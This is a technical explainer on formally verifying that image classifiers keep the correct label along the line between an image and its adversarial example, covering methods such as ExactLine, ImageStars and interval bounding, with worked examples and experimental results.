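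m = 1 − 4 · ReLU(s − 0.5) + 8 · ReLU(s − 1) − 8 · ReLU(s − 1.5).

The first affine layer computes the inputs of the three ReLUs. At the clean image, s is 0 and the inputs are Q = (−0.5, −1, −1.5). At the adversarial example, s is 2 and they are R = (1.5, 1, 0.5). Each input rises by 2 along the segment, so the formula for the breakpoints gives

0.5/2 = 0.25, 1/2 = 0.5 and 1.5/2 = 0.75.

The last layer is affine and adds nothing. There are four linear pieces, and the table gives the values at their ends.

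| Position α | s | ReLU(s − 0.5) | ReLU(s − 1) | ReLU(s − 1.5) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

On the first piece the margin stays at 1. On each of the other three it changes sign, and the crossings are at

0.25 + 0.25 · 1/(1 + 1) = 0.375
0.5 + 0.25 · (−1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.625
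0.75 + 0.25 · 1/(1 + 1) = 0.875.

The label is correct from 0 up to 0.375, wrong from there to 0.625, correct again up to 0.875, and wrong from there to the adversarial example. The two classes tie at the three crossings, and a tie counts as a failure.

The verdict on any interval follows from the endpoint rule:

- On [0, 0.3], the positions to check are 0, 0.25 and 0.3. The margins are 1, 1 and 0.6, so the property holds.
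- On [0.65, 0.85], they are 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. The margins are 0.2, 1 and 0.2, and the property holds here too, even though the label is wrong at some positions closer to the clean image.
- On [0, 0.7], the margin is 1 at one end and 0.6 at the other, so both ends have the correct label. But the breakpoint at 0.5 lies between them with a margin of −1, and the property fails.

Testing the blends at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 gives margins of 1, 1/3, 1/3 and −1. These results suggest that the label changes once, in the last third of the segment. The tests miss the stretch from 0.375 to 0.625, a quarter of the segment, where the label is also wrong.

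The example has only one ReLU layer, but a second one can split the pieces again. Suppose the network passed the value m through one more ReLU. That neuron would switch wherever m is zero, adding breakpoints at 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 and turning four pieces into seven. Finding a breakpoint, like finding a crossing, means solving for the zero of an affine function.

### How exact the answer is

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but Sotoudeh and Thakur compute with rounded numbers, so their breakpoints can be slightly out of place. They found the errors small in practice. In the worked example, the margin changes by at most 8 per unit of α, so moving a breakpoint by a millionth changes the margin by at most eight millionths. That could affect the verdict only if the margin were already that close to zero. The margin can change much faster in a real network, so it is worth reporting its size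 at the breakpoints along with the verdict.

According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, users who need certainty can either change the program to compute with exact fractions or run it as it is and then confirm the result with more precise numbers. In the documentation of their public code, *SyReNN* (hosted by the account 95616ARG), the developers warn of "non-linear hotspots", which usually occur when the analysed region includes the origin, the point where every input is zero. Most neurons' inputs are then close to zero throughout the network, so a tiny rounding error can decide which mode a neuron is in. The developers recommend avoiding the origin where possible.

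### The strip of "strong left" advice

The aircraft network from the earlier example, where samples along a line missed a zone of "strong left" advice, is one of the 45 small networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned planes. Each network takes the distance to the other plane, two angles and the two planes' speeds, and computes a score for each of five pieces of advice. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed, "weak left" and "weak right" mean turning at 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" mean turning at 3. The network outputs the advice with the lowest score, so the margin is the lowest score of any other advice minus the score of the advice in question. The endpoint rule is otherwise the same.

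Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) had already used bounds to analyse lines of this kind in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. In one test, they fixed the angles and speeds and checked whether the network advised "strong right" at every distance from 400 to 10,000 feet. Their program split this range into 262,144 small intervals, proved 163,915 of them safe, and placed the end of the safe stretch at about 6,402 feet. One interval remained undecided, probably the one containing the crossing, where no bound can prove the margin positive or negative. ExactLine doesn't need such fine splitting because it computes the crossing from the values at the two ends of a linear piece.

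The strip that Sotoudeh and Thakur found with ExactLine lies between the sampled distances in a head-on encounter. The advice changes from weak to strong and then back, as the label does in the worked example. Both kinds of advice turn the plane to the same side, so the strip isn't clearly a mistake. But an engineer using the samples to find the distance at which the network first outputs a sharp turn would have got the wrong answer.

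They then overlaid many such lines, some with varying distance and some with varying angle. The grid showed more strips of strong turns among weak ones. More seriously, it showed a region where the other plane is behind and to the left and the network advises a weak left turn, towards that plane. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) shows the same fault as a band on a map of the advice, where "weak right" would have turned the plane away. The samples in the original comparison were too sparse to show most of this behaviour.

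A grid of lines gives exact results only on the lines. The later work also covers the space between them by splitting a flat, two-dimensional slice of the inputs into polygons on which the network is affine. Within each polygon, a straight line separates two kinds of advice, just as a single point does within a linear piece of a segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur mapped eight such slices of ACAS Xu exactly, in 10 to 13 seconds each. Checking the labels between an image and its adversarial example takes only one dimension, because every blend of the two lies on the segment joining them.

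Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the error from sampling along a line between two images, though they were computing integrated gradients rather than checking labels. Integrated gradients rates how much each pixel contributed to a network's output. It averages the network's gradient, its sensitivity to each pixel, along the line to the image from a black image, not from an adversarial example. The gradient is constant on each linear piece, so ExactLine gives the average exactly. On three networks for CIFAR-10, the usual approximation from samples was off by 24 to 45 percent on average, even with the recommended number of samples. Excluding images that needed more than 1,000 samples, it took about 140 to 270 samples on average to bring the error down to 5 percent. Missing a short stretch of the line hardly changes an average, but a single wrong label in that stretch makes the segment property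 false.

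## What exact checking costs, and how bounding avoids it

ExactLine's running time depends mainly on how many linear pieces it carries through the network. In a network with l ReLU layers of d neurons each, every neuron adds at most one breakpoint to a piece, so each layer cuts a piece into at most d + 1 smaller ones. After l layers there are at most (d + 1)^l pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur write this as O(d^l), meaning that for a fixed number of layers the count grows no faster than d^l. Two layers of 100 neurons can produce at most 101² = 10,201 pieces. For ten such layers the limit is about 10²⁰, too many for any computer to list.

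### Networks that reach the limit

Some specially designed networks do have this many pieces. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, give an example with four ReLUs per layer. The input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and the first layer computes

F(x) = ReLU(4x) − ReLU(8x − 2) + ReLU(6.5x − 3.25) − ReLU(12.5x − 11.25).

F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.25, falls to 0 at 0.5, rises to 1 at 0.9 and falls back to 0 at 1. The second layer applies F again. Each of the four pieces of F covers every value from 0 to 1, so the second layer splits each one into four, and F(F(x)) has 16 pieces. With L layers there are 4^L pieces. Ten layers, with only 40 neurons in total, give more than a million. The same construction with n neurons per layer gives n^L pieces, so no general bound on the number of pieces can be much better than O(d^l).

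These constructions are fragile. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) took a network of 3n + 4 neurons whose output is a sawtooth with 2^n teeth, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases. The number of pieces fell sharply.

### How many pieces a line usually crosses

Hanin and Rolnick then proved that in a network with random weights, such as an untrained one, the average number of pieces a line crosses is proportional to the number of neurons times the length of the line. Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly doubles the average, whereas it squares the worst case.

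They explain this one neuron at a time. A neuron switches where the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a level set by its bias. If the sum changes at a moderate rate along the line, it can't cross a wide range many times. If the bias is also random and spread out, the level is unlikely to be one that the sum crosses often. Each neuron then adds a roughly constant number of breakpoints on average.

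The theorem assumes that the weights and biases are random and have continuous distributions. For the upper bound, the weights and biases must also be independent of each other. With N ReLUs, the average number of breakpoints per unit of length is then at most

2 · N · C_grad · C_bias,

where C_grad is a limit on the average size of any neuron's gradient and C_bias is the highest value of any bias's probability density. The zigzag network shows why the gradient matters. Each of its 4^L pieces covers the full range from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 4^L, and no fixed limit on the gradient holds for every depth.

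Training could change the gradients and biases, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted pieces while training networks on MNIST, along lines through the origin and a training image. At the start there was about one piece per neuron. The count fell a little early in training and rose again later, but always stayed within a small factor of the number of neurons. The networks reached 95 to 98 percent accuracy, so the result holds for accurate networks, though only for small ones on an easy task.

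The theorem doesn't cover adversarial segments, even in random networks, because it averages over networks for a line fixed in advance. The direction of an adversarial segment depends on the network's weights.

For three larger CIFAR-10 classifiers, Sotoudeh and Thakur counted an average of 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 pieces along lines from a black image to a test image. Those lines are far longer than a typical adversarial segment. If the pieces were evenly spread, a segment a hundredth as long would cross about 26 to 141 of them. The true number could be quite different, because the pieces may be more closely spaced near the image or in the direction of the attack.

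Thousands of pieces are manageable. ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. On networks for ImageNet, a collection of large photographs, it took over an hour, mostly because of the very large max-pooling layers. On these networks, it also often needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, because it stores a layer's outputs at every position on its list. To save memory, Sotoudeh and Thakur's program splits the segment when necessary and handles the parts separately, but this doesn't reduce the number of pieces.

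### Why the number of inputs matters

The same approach works in principle for sets of images with more than one free number, but the number of regions grows much faster. In the network with two layers of 100 neurons, each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line in a flat two-dimensional slice of pixel space, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions. The second layer can divide each region in the same way, which gives up to 25.5 million regions, compared with at most 10,201 pieces on a line. With 784 free pixels, the only general limit is the number of ways to set 200 neurons on or off, which is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

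Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that going through all the regions takes about d^(lk) steps for l ReLU layers of width d and k inputs. With k = 1, this is the bound for a line. They also prove that no method can do essentially better in the worst case if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This is a widely used assumption that certain logic puzzles with n variables take time exponential in n. The number of inputs has to appear in the exponent even when the network has a single ReLU layer. They show this by turning a hard graph problem into a network. The problem is to choose one vertex of each of k colours so that every two chosen vertices are connected, and the network has one input for each colour.

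For a fixed number of layers, d^l is a polynomial in d, so ExactLine runs in polynomial time. Froese and colleagues proved that the problem becomes NP-hard if the number of layers is unlimited, even for a single input, which is all a line has.

Their proof encodes several choices as one number. Suppose a logical formula has ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and we want to know whether setting some three of them to true satisfies it. The input 472 can stand for variables 4, 7 and 2. The first layer finds the leading digit by counting how many of the thresholds 100, 200, ..., 900 the input has reached, using two ReLUs per threshold. After subtracting 400, the second layer finds the 7 the same way, and the third finds the 2. The remaining layers evaluate the formula and give a positive output only if the choice satisfies it, so searching the line from 0 to 999 for a positive output is equivalent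 to searching all the combinations. Rescaling the numbers to run from 0 to 1 extends the result to segments. Under the same hypothesis, the exponent has to grow with the number of layers, and in the worst case ExactLine is close to the best possible method.

Rescaling puts the thresholds extremely close together, and a trained network is unlikely to have such finely tuned weights. Still, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that adding a little random noise to the parameters does not make every network easy to verify, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. The proof uses a network with one hidden layer and noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005. The network encodes a formula, and its output differs depending on whether the formula is satisfiable or every assignment violates at least a tenth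 of the clauses. This difference grows with the size of the formula, which keeps the noise from hiding the answer.

But that network needs one input for every variable in the formula, and Soltanalian does not rule out fast methods for a fixed number of inputs. How noise affects lines through very deep networks therefore remains an open question. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem gives some reason for optimism, but its constant can be huge when gradients grow with depth.

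### Replacing pieces with boxes

When there are too many pieces to track, a program can give up some precision. ApproxLine, by Mirman and colleagues, replaces short neighbouring pieces with a single bounding box. It also records what fraction of the original line each box or remaining segment represents.

In one example, a ReLU layer cuts a chain into six pieces. The first five are short and close together and make up 0.6 of the line. ApproxLine encloses them in one box and keeps the last piece, which makes up 0.4, as a segment, so it stores four points instead of seven. The next layer is affine, so the program computes exactly where the segment goes and uses interval arithmetic for the box. At the output, the desired class scores higher everywhere in the box, which proves that at least 0.6 of the line gets that label. Part of the remaining segment gets the wrong label. The program can cautiously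 leave the whole segment out of the count, or it can cut the segment where the label changes and add the exact share that is correct.

A box near the output may contain both correct and incorrect scores. ApproxLine excludes such a box's weight from the lower bound on the correctly labelled fraction but includes it in the upper bound, so the two bounds differ by the total weight of these undecided boxes. An upper bound below 1 disproves the segment property, while a lower bound of 1 proves it except possibly at isolated points where the margin is zero.

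Mirman and colleagues tested this on pictures of faces, with a generator and a detector of facial attributes that had almost 99,000 neurons in total. The average gap was below 0.002, and the computation took less than 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of memory on the same 12-gigabyte graphics card. In one test, they gradually added a moustache to a face and found that the fraction of the line where the detector's answer for "no beard" stayed the same was between 0.83522 and 0.83528.

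These lines ran through the generator's latent space, and the generator bent them into complicated curves before they reached the detector. A segment in pixel space is straight when it enters the classifier, so it should have fewer pieces. Mirman and colleagues say the growth in pieces is not a significant concern for classifiers alone. For the segment property, then, boxes are mainly useful on networks so large that the exact method runs out of memory.

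### Bounding the margin and halving the range

Another way to avoid listing the pieces is to compute a lower bound on the margin over a whole range of positions. If the bound is positive, the property holds on that range. Otherwise, the program tests a blend inside the range, such as the midpoint. If the margin there is zero or less, the property is false. If it is positive, the program halves the range and repeats the process on each half.

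The two-pixel network from the worked example shows how this goes. With s = 2α, its margin is

m = 1 − 4 · ReLU(s − 0.5) + 8 · ReLU(s − 1) − 8 · ReLU(s − 1.5).

On [0, 0.3], s lies between 0 and 0.6. The first ReLU is at most 0.1 and the other two are zero, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which proves the property on that range in one step.

On [0.65, 0.75], s lies between 1.3 and 1.5. The first ReLU is between 0.8 and 1, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third is zero. The lower bound is 1 − 4 · 1 + 8 · 0.3 = −0.6, which proves nothing, although the true minimum is 0.2. The bound is too low because it combines the highest value of the first ReLU with the lowest value of the second. Both rise with α, so these two values never occur at the same position. Halving the range reduces the error:

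| Range of α | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 to 0.75 | −0.6 | halve |
| 0.65 to 0.7 | −0.2 | halve |
| 0.7 to 0.75 | 0.2 | proved |
| 0.65 to 0.675 | 0 | halve |
| 0.675 to 0.7 | 0.2 | proved |
| 0.65 to 0.6625 | 0.1 | proved |
| 0.6625 to 0.675 | 0.2 | proved |

After computing seven bounds, the program has proved that the property holds on the whole range. In this stretch, each bound is too low by eight times the width of its range, so the program needs narrower ranges where the margin is closer to zero. In a deep network the factor can be far larger, because the errors can multiply from layer to layer. The amount of computation ExactLine needs depends on the number of pieces, not on the size of the margin. Halving may never end if the margin touches zero at one position without going below it. The property is then false, but the program can refute it only by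 testing exactly that position.

Linear bounds, which treat each quantity as an expression in α, avoid much of this work. On [0.65, 0.75], the first two neurons are on throughout and the third is off, so the margin is

1 − 4(s − 0.5) + 8(s − 1) = 4s − 5 = 8α − 5.

This is lowest at 0.65, where it equals 0.2. The bound is exact because no neuron changes sign in this range, and one step is enough.

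If a neuron does switch inside the range, the method replaces its output with a straight line that lies above or below it. On [0.7, 0.8], the input of the third neuron rises from −0.1 to 0.1. Its output starts at 0, ends at 0.1 and never lies above the straight line between those values, which is 0.5(s − 1.4). The margin is therefore at least

4s − 5 − 8 · 0.5(s − 1.4) = 0.6.

This bound happens to equal the true minimum, while interval arithmetic gives −1, but a switching neuron usually causes some error. Halving the range helps because fewer neurons switch in a shorter range, and the outputs of those that still switch are closer to the straight lines that replace them.

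### How current verifiers split a problem

Branch-and-bound verifiers can split the input range, or they can split on a neuron and treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, call splitting the input range simple but inefficient when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ parts. With one input, splitting the range avoids this problem, since ten rounds of halving give at most 1,024 parts.

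α,β-CROWN can split either way (the α in its name has nothing to do with positions on the segment). MathWorks reproduces a settings file for running it on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. The file switches on input splitting, selects linear bounds of the CROWN type and sets a batch size of 1,000. On a segment, the verifier doesn't even have to decide which input to halve.

The user may have to choose these settings, because a verifier set up for whole images may split on neurons by default. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this yearly competition ran all the tools on standard cloud hardware but used parameters supplied by their developers. A fair comparison on segments would also need to let developers choose the settings, since a tool tuned for 784 independent pixels could look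 much slower than it has to be.

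## Passing a short stretch of the segment through a large network

VGG19, the network that labelled a bell pepper blend as a strawberry, has about 15 million ReLUs. In a network this large, even the intermediate results for a simple set of images can fill a computer's memory. Tran and colleagues got results for VGG19 by analyzing only windows that cover one or two ten-millionths of a segment. They described each window with an ImageStar, a data structure that represents infinitely many images at once.

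### How an ImageStar passes through a layer

An ImageStar is made up of a fixed image, called the anchor, and other images, called generators, that are added to it in variable amounts. For a window, the anchor is the clean image x, and the only generator is x' − x, whose coefficient α satisfies l ≤ α ≤ l + δ. A set in which 20 pixels vary independently needs 20 generators, each nonzero at only one pixel.

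A convolutional layer multiplies small patches of the image by weights and adds a constant. It is affine, so it keeps a window straight. The program applies the whole layer to the anchor and the layer without its constant to the generator, and leaves the constraint on α unchanged. The result is exact, and each affine layer takes about as much computation as running it on two images.

A ReLU layer is harder because a neuron may switch inside the set. In an example from Tran and colleagues, α runs from −2 to 2 and a neuron's input is α − 1, so the input runs from −3 to 1. Their exact scheme splits the ImageStar in two at α = 1. One part has output 0 and the other has output α − 1. Their approximate scheme keeps a single set and replaces the neuron's output with a new variable β, with the constraints

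β ≥ 0, β ≥ α − 1 and β ≤ 0.25α + 0.5.

On a plot of β against α, these constraints enclose a triangle. The true output runs along its two lower edges. The upper edge joins the outputs at the two ends, which are 0 and 1. The triangle contains every true output, but also many values that the neuron never produces.

The exact and approximate schemes also handle max-pooling layers. Suppose a patch contains the values 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0, again with α from −2 to 2. The maximum is 3 up to α = −1 and 4 + α above that, so the exact scheme splits the set at −1. The approximate scheme adds a variable β that must be at least 4 + α, at least 3, and at most 6, the highest value any entry can reach.

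The approximation can lose the relationship between neurons, as in this small invented example. Two neurons both have the input α − 1, and the margin is 0.5 plus the first neuron's output minus the second's. The outputs are always equal, so the margin is always 0.5 and the exact scheme proves the property. The approximate scheme represents the outputs with two variables, β₁ and β₂, and does not record that they are equal. At α = 1, β₁ may be 0 while β₂ is 0.75, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.25 and the scheme returns "unknown".

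### What the exact scheme does with a single coefficient

The exact ImageStar scheme can require an impractical amount of computation for general sets of images, because a ReLU layer with N neurons may split one ImageStar into as many as 2^N. A window has only one coefficient, so each split cuts an interval of positions at a breakpoint, and the scheme finds the same linear pieces as ExactLine.

To find which neurons can switch, the program needs the range of each neuron's input. With one coefficient, the input takes its extreme values at the two ends of the interval. Once the approximate scheme has added more variables, finding a range means solving a linear program, that is, maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. Tran and colleagues estimate that a single layer with 224 × 224 × 32 values would take about ten hours at a hundredth of a second per linear program.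 Their program therefore computes rough ranges first to rule out most neurons, and solves linear programs only for the rest. Even so, the ReLU and max-pooling layers took nearly all the time in a test on VGG19.

After the last layer, the program checks whether the correct class has the highest score throughout the set. An ImageStar stores the scores as expressions in its coefficients, so the program can bound the differences between scores directly, even when the scores' ranges overlap.

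### The windows on the bell pepper segments

Tran and colleagues took 20 photographs of bell peppers and attacked them with the DeepFool program from Foolbox, a public library of attacks. In the main experiment, the windows started at 0.96, 0.97 or 0.98 and had a width of 0.0000001 or 0.0000002. The approximate scheme gave these results:

| Start of the window | VGG16: images proved | VGG19: images proved |
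|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 0.97 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 0.98 | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The shares of cases proved were the same for both widths. Tran and colleagues list times of 314 to 339 seconds across the combinations of network, start and width, on an ordinary desktop computer with eight processor threads. The approximate scheme can't refute a property, so the three unproved cases on VGG16 may contain wrong labels or may be undecided. The number of proved cases stays at 17 for starts from 0.96 to 0.98, which suggests that the same three images failed each time for a reason unrelated to the nearby boundary.

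A further test compared the exact and approximate schemes on one photograph, with windows spread more widely along the segment. On VGG16, both schemes proved every window, including one that started at 0.98999, and each run took about a minute. VGG19 gave more varied results:

| Start | Exact, narrow window | Exact, wide window | Approximate, narrow window | Approximate, wide window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
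| 0.5 | proved, 234 s | proved, 1,770 s | proved, 72 s | proved, 197 s |
| 0.8 | proved, 67 s | proved, 175 s | proved, 63 s | proved, 201 s |
| 0.95 | proved, 73 s | proved, 146 s | proved, 68 s | proved, 122 s |
| 0.97 | proved, 77 s | proved, 122 s | proved, 64 s | proved, 107 s |
| 0.98 | refuted, 68 s | refuted, 205 s | unknown, 64 s | unknown, 107 s |
| 0.98999 | refuted, 72 s | refuted, 107 s | unknown, 68 s | unknown, 101 s |

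The narrow windows are one ten-millionth of the segment wide, and the wide ones are two ten-millionths. In the windows at 0.98 and beyond, the exact scheme found blends that VGG19 labels wrongly, including the strawberry. The label is correct just after 0.97 and wrong somewhere in the window at 0.98, so it changes at least once between those points. The test does not cover the long gaps between the other windows, where the label could change and change back.

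For windows this short, a much faster check would probably have found the same errors. *Image Classification*, a current tutorial for NNV, the program in which Tran and colleagues implemented ImageStars, recommends running the network on the original image and on two extreme images before starting the full analysis. For a window, the natural images to test are its two ends. A wrong label at either end refutes the property in a fraction of a second and could have replaced the approximate scheme's "unknown" with a definite answer.

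The tutorial builds its ImageStar from a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. Setting these limits from the two ends of a window gives the box around the window. To describe only the window, the user has to supply the anchor, the single generator and the limits on α instead.

### How little of the segment a window covers

Even a pixel that differs by 5 levels out of 255 between the clean image and the adversarial example changes by only a millionth of a level across the wider window. Networks commonly compute with 32-bit numbers, which are about eight millionths apart near 100, so most pixels would have the same value at both ends of the window. A proof for such a window covers infinitely many images in theory, but in practice it adds little to a test of one image.

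Counting ReLUs leads to a similar conclusion. If each of VGG19's 15 million ReLUs switched once on the segment, at evenly spread positions, the wider window would contain about three breakpoints. The real number is probably lower on average, because a DeepFool segment is so short that most neurons are unlikely to switch at all. When no neuron switches and every max-pooling patch keeps the same largest entry, the margins at the two ends of the window determine whether the property holds. The verifier then has to prove that nothing switches in between.

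DeepPoly, which Tran and colleagues call the polytope method, proved the same share of these windows as the approximate ImageStar scheme in every combination, and usually took about as long. DeepPoly keeps only one lower edge of the triangle for each switching neuron. If few neurons switch, both methods have little to approximate, which may also explain why they proved the same share.

ImageStars have a clear advantage over DeepPoly when many pixels can vary independently, but this advantage doesn't appear on the VGG windows. Tran and colleagues also took 100 handwritten digits and let about 25 bright pixels in each one take any value from black to 1.5 percent of their original brightness. On a medium-sized network, the approximate ImageStar scheme proved that the label stayed correct for 88 of the digits, compared with 38 for DeepPoly. On the largest network, ImageStars proved 99, while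 DeepPoly ran out of memory.

Each window takes one minute on VGG16, so a single computer would need about nine years for the 4.75 million windows that cover one segment up to position 0.95. Wider windows would reduce this total. Doubling the width on VGG16 left the time per window unchanged, so most of the minute is probably fixed overhead for each run, and much wider windows might have taken no longer. On VGG19, however, doubling the width at position 0.5 raised the exact scheme's time from about 4 minutes to almost 30. Tran and colleagues attribute such increases to the larger number of splits.

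They conclude that the size of the input set limits verification more than anything else, and that every method they know of, including their own, handles large networks only when the set is small. This conclusion is reasonable given their experiments, but it applies less to methods designed for lines, such as ExactLine, which can cover a whole segment in one run instead of millions if the machine has enough memory.

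### Why the proofs reach almost to 98 percent

The high success rates at 0.96 to 0.98 may be due as much to DeepFool as to the networks. In DeepFool, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final change by 2 percent, which tends to put the boundary at position 1/1.02 ≈ 0.9804 on the segment. All the windows in the main experiment lie just below that position, where the label would still be correct.

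This is an inference, because the paper does not give the attack's settings. Foolbox now has an overshoot setting for DeepFool, with a default of 0.02. But the manual for version 1.8.0 does not list this setting, and neither does *Gradient-based attacks*, a page of the manual for version 2.3.0. Tran and colleagues cite an article on an even older version, 0.8.0. The older versions may have fixed the overshoot at the same 2 percent, used a different number, or applied the overshoot by a different rule.

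The results only partly fit the inference. VGG19 had the correct label on 19 of the 20 images at 0.98, as expected if most of the boundaries were at 0.9804. If the photograph from the comparison of schemes is one of those 20, it must be the exception, because its label was already wrong at 0.98. This could happen if DeepFool's last step had gone slightly past the boundary before the lengthening. But VGG16 still had the correct label at 0.98999, so the boundary on that segment must be closer to the adversarial example than a 2 percent overshoot would put it.

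If the inference is broadly right, a proof at 0.97 mostly confirms that DeepFool found a nearby boundary and stepped just over it. A very fragile network would pass the same test, because the attack would produce a shorter segment with the boundary again at about 0.98. Comparing networks requires the distance in pixel values from the clean image to the boundary, which the table of proved windows does not include.

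The VGG results give only weak support to Tran and colleagues' remark that deep networks seem more robust than shallow ones. They cover 20 photographs of one class. At 0.96 and 0.97, VGG16 and VGG19 gave different results on only three of them, all in favour of VGG19. If the networks were equally good and chance decided each of the three, all three would favour the same network one time in four. The single-photograph comparison favours VGG16, which passed at 0.98 while VGG19 failed.

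The results for the digit networks give somewhat more support to the idea that depth helps. With about 25 pixels darkened, the scheme verified 71 of 100 images on the small network, 88 on the medium one and 99 on the large one. But the medium and large networks were also more accurate on ordinary digits, at 99.7 and 99.9 percent compared with 98 percent for the small one, so depth may not be the cause. Testing whether it is would require many classes, several networks of each depth and distances measured in pixels.

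### Sparse ImageStars and larger sets

Memory is the main obstacle to widening the windows with the approximate scheme, because every switching neuron adds a variable and a generator. If 100 neurons switch in VGG19's first ReLU layer, the next layer receives 100 extra generators, each with 224 × 224 × 64 values. Tran and colleagues estimate that these generators need about 2.4 gigabytes of memory, and the network has many more layers after that.

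Most of those values are zeros. A new generator starts with a single non-zero entry, at the neuron that switched. The next convolution in VGG19 combines 3 by 3 patches and has 64 filters, so it spreads that entry to at most 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 values out of 3.2 million. In *StarV* (2025), Tran, Choi and colleagues introduced the SparseImageStar, which stores only the non-zero values and their locations. Their program can apply a convolution to this compressed form without unpacking it. For a photograph with 20 varying pixels, it needed at most 39 megabytes on VGG16, while ordinary ImageStars needed up to 590.

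They then tested VGG16 on a photograph of corn, letting between 200 and 3,000 randomly chosen pixels vary independently by up to a thousandth of a level out of 255. The table gives the time of the faster sparse format and the results of three other tools, with a limit of 12 hours:

| Varying pixels | Sparse ImageStars | nnenum | β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11 minutes | 12 minutes | 7.4 hours | timed out |
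| 400 | 18 minutes | 23 minutes | timed out | timed out |
| 1,000 | 42 minutes | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| 3,000 | 2.1 hours | out of memory | timed out | timed out |

The other three tools ran on a version of the network with ReLUs in place of the max-pooling layers. On all four problems, NNV, DeepPoly and ordinary ImageStars ran out of memory, and Marabou timed out. A verifier gains little from splitting the input range when there are hundreds of free inputs, so α,β-CROWN's poor times do not show how it would perform on a window with one input.

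These sets are much larger than the 2020 windows. Each varying pixel has a range of two thousandths of a level, 2,000 times as far as a pixel that differs by 5 levels between the two images moves in the wider window. But the sets don't contain any stretch of a typical adversarial segment, because they fix all but 3,000 pixels and DeepFool usually changes nearly every one. Since so many pixels change, sparse storage also saves almost nothing on the generator x' − x itself. It would help with the variables that switching neurons add, so much wider windows on VGG networks may now be practical. No one appears to have published an attempt to repeat the bell pepper experiment this way.

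The NNV tutorial recommends conformal prediction for networks that can't be fully analyzed. This statistical method uses sampled inputs to give a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. It is a poor substitute for a proof about a segment, because the samples can miss a narrow stretch of wrong labels.

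## What a verified segment guarantees

A proof of the segment property covers every blend of the two images in the stated interval. On its own, it doesn't cover images off the line, and it applies to the network as a mathematical function, not to the program that runs it. How far the guarantee extends beyond these limits depends on the size of the margin, so it is useful to know the smallest margin on the interval as well as whether the property holds.

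### Segments and balls

A robustness proof for a whole ball also covers every segment inside it. If the adversarial example lies at distance 1 from the clean image and a verifier proves robustness within distance 0.3, the network labels every point on the segment correctly up to position 0.3. Conversely, if the network gives a wrong label at position 0.4, no ball of radius 0.4 or more around the clean image is robust.

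But no finite number of verified segments implies ball robustness. Suppose someone has verified a million segments inside a ball. Segments have length but no volume, so almost every image in the ball lies off all of them. Pick one such image, c. Since there are only finitely many segments, c lies at least some small distance r from all of them. Now subtract this spike from the score of the correct class:

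C · ReLU(1 − (|z₁ − c₁| + … + |zₙ − cₙ|)/r).

The spike has height C at c and is zero at every image at distance r or more from c. An absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, so the network with the spike added is still a ReLU network. If C is large enough, this network mislabels c, but its scores on the million segments are unchanged.

### How much room the margin leaves around the line

The spike works because it is steep. If the margin can't change quickly, a proof for the line also protects images near it. Suppose the margin is at least μ on the interval and changes by at most K per unit of distance in pixel space. For an image z at distance r from a verified blend p,

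m(z) ≥ m(p) − K · r ≥ μ − K · r,

which is positive whenever r is less than μ/K. The network therefore labels every image closer than μ/K to the verified part correctly. These images form a tube around it.

The two-pixel network from the earlier worked example has the margin

m = 1 − 4 · ReLU(s − 0.5) + 8 · ReLU(s − 1) − 8 · ReLU(s − 1.5), with s = x1 + x2,

on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The margin never changes by more than 4 per unit of s, and a step of length 1 changes s by at most √2, so K = 4√2. On [0, 0.3] the least margin is 0.6, and the radius of the tube is 0.6/(4√2), or about 0.106. This is the true distance to the boundary. The label first changes where s = 0.75, the blend at 0.3 has s = 0.6, and the shortest way from one to the other has length 0.15/√2 ≈ 0.106. The bound is exact here because the margin falls at its steepest rate all the way. On [0, 0.2] it gives 0.177,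 while the true distance is 0.247, because the margin stays flat at first.

The crossing is at 0.375, and the tube gets thinner as the interval approaches it:

| Interval | Least margin | Radius of the tube |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 1 | 0.177 |
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.106 |
| 0 to 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.035 |
| 0 to 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| 0 to 0.374 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

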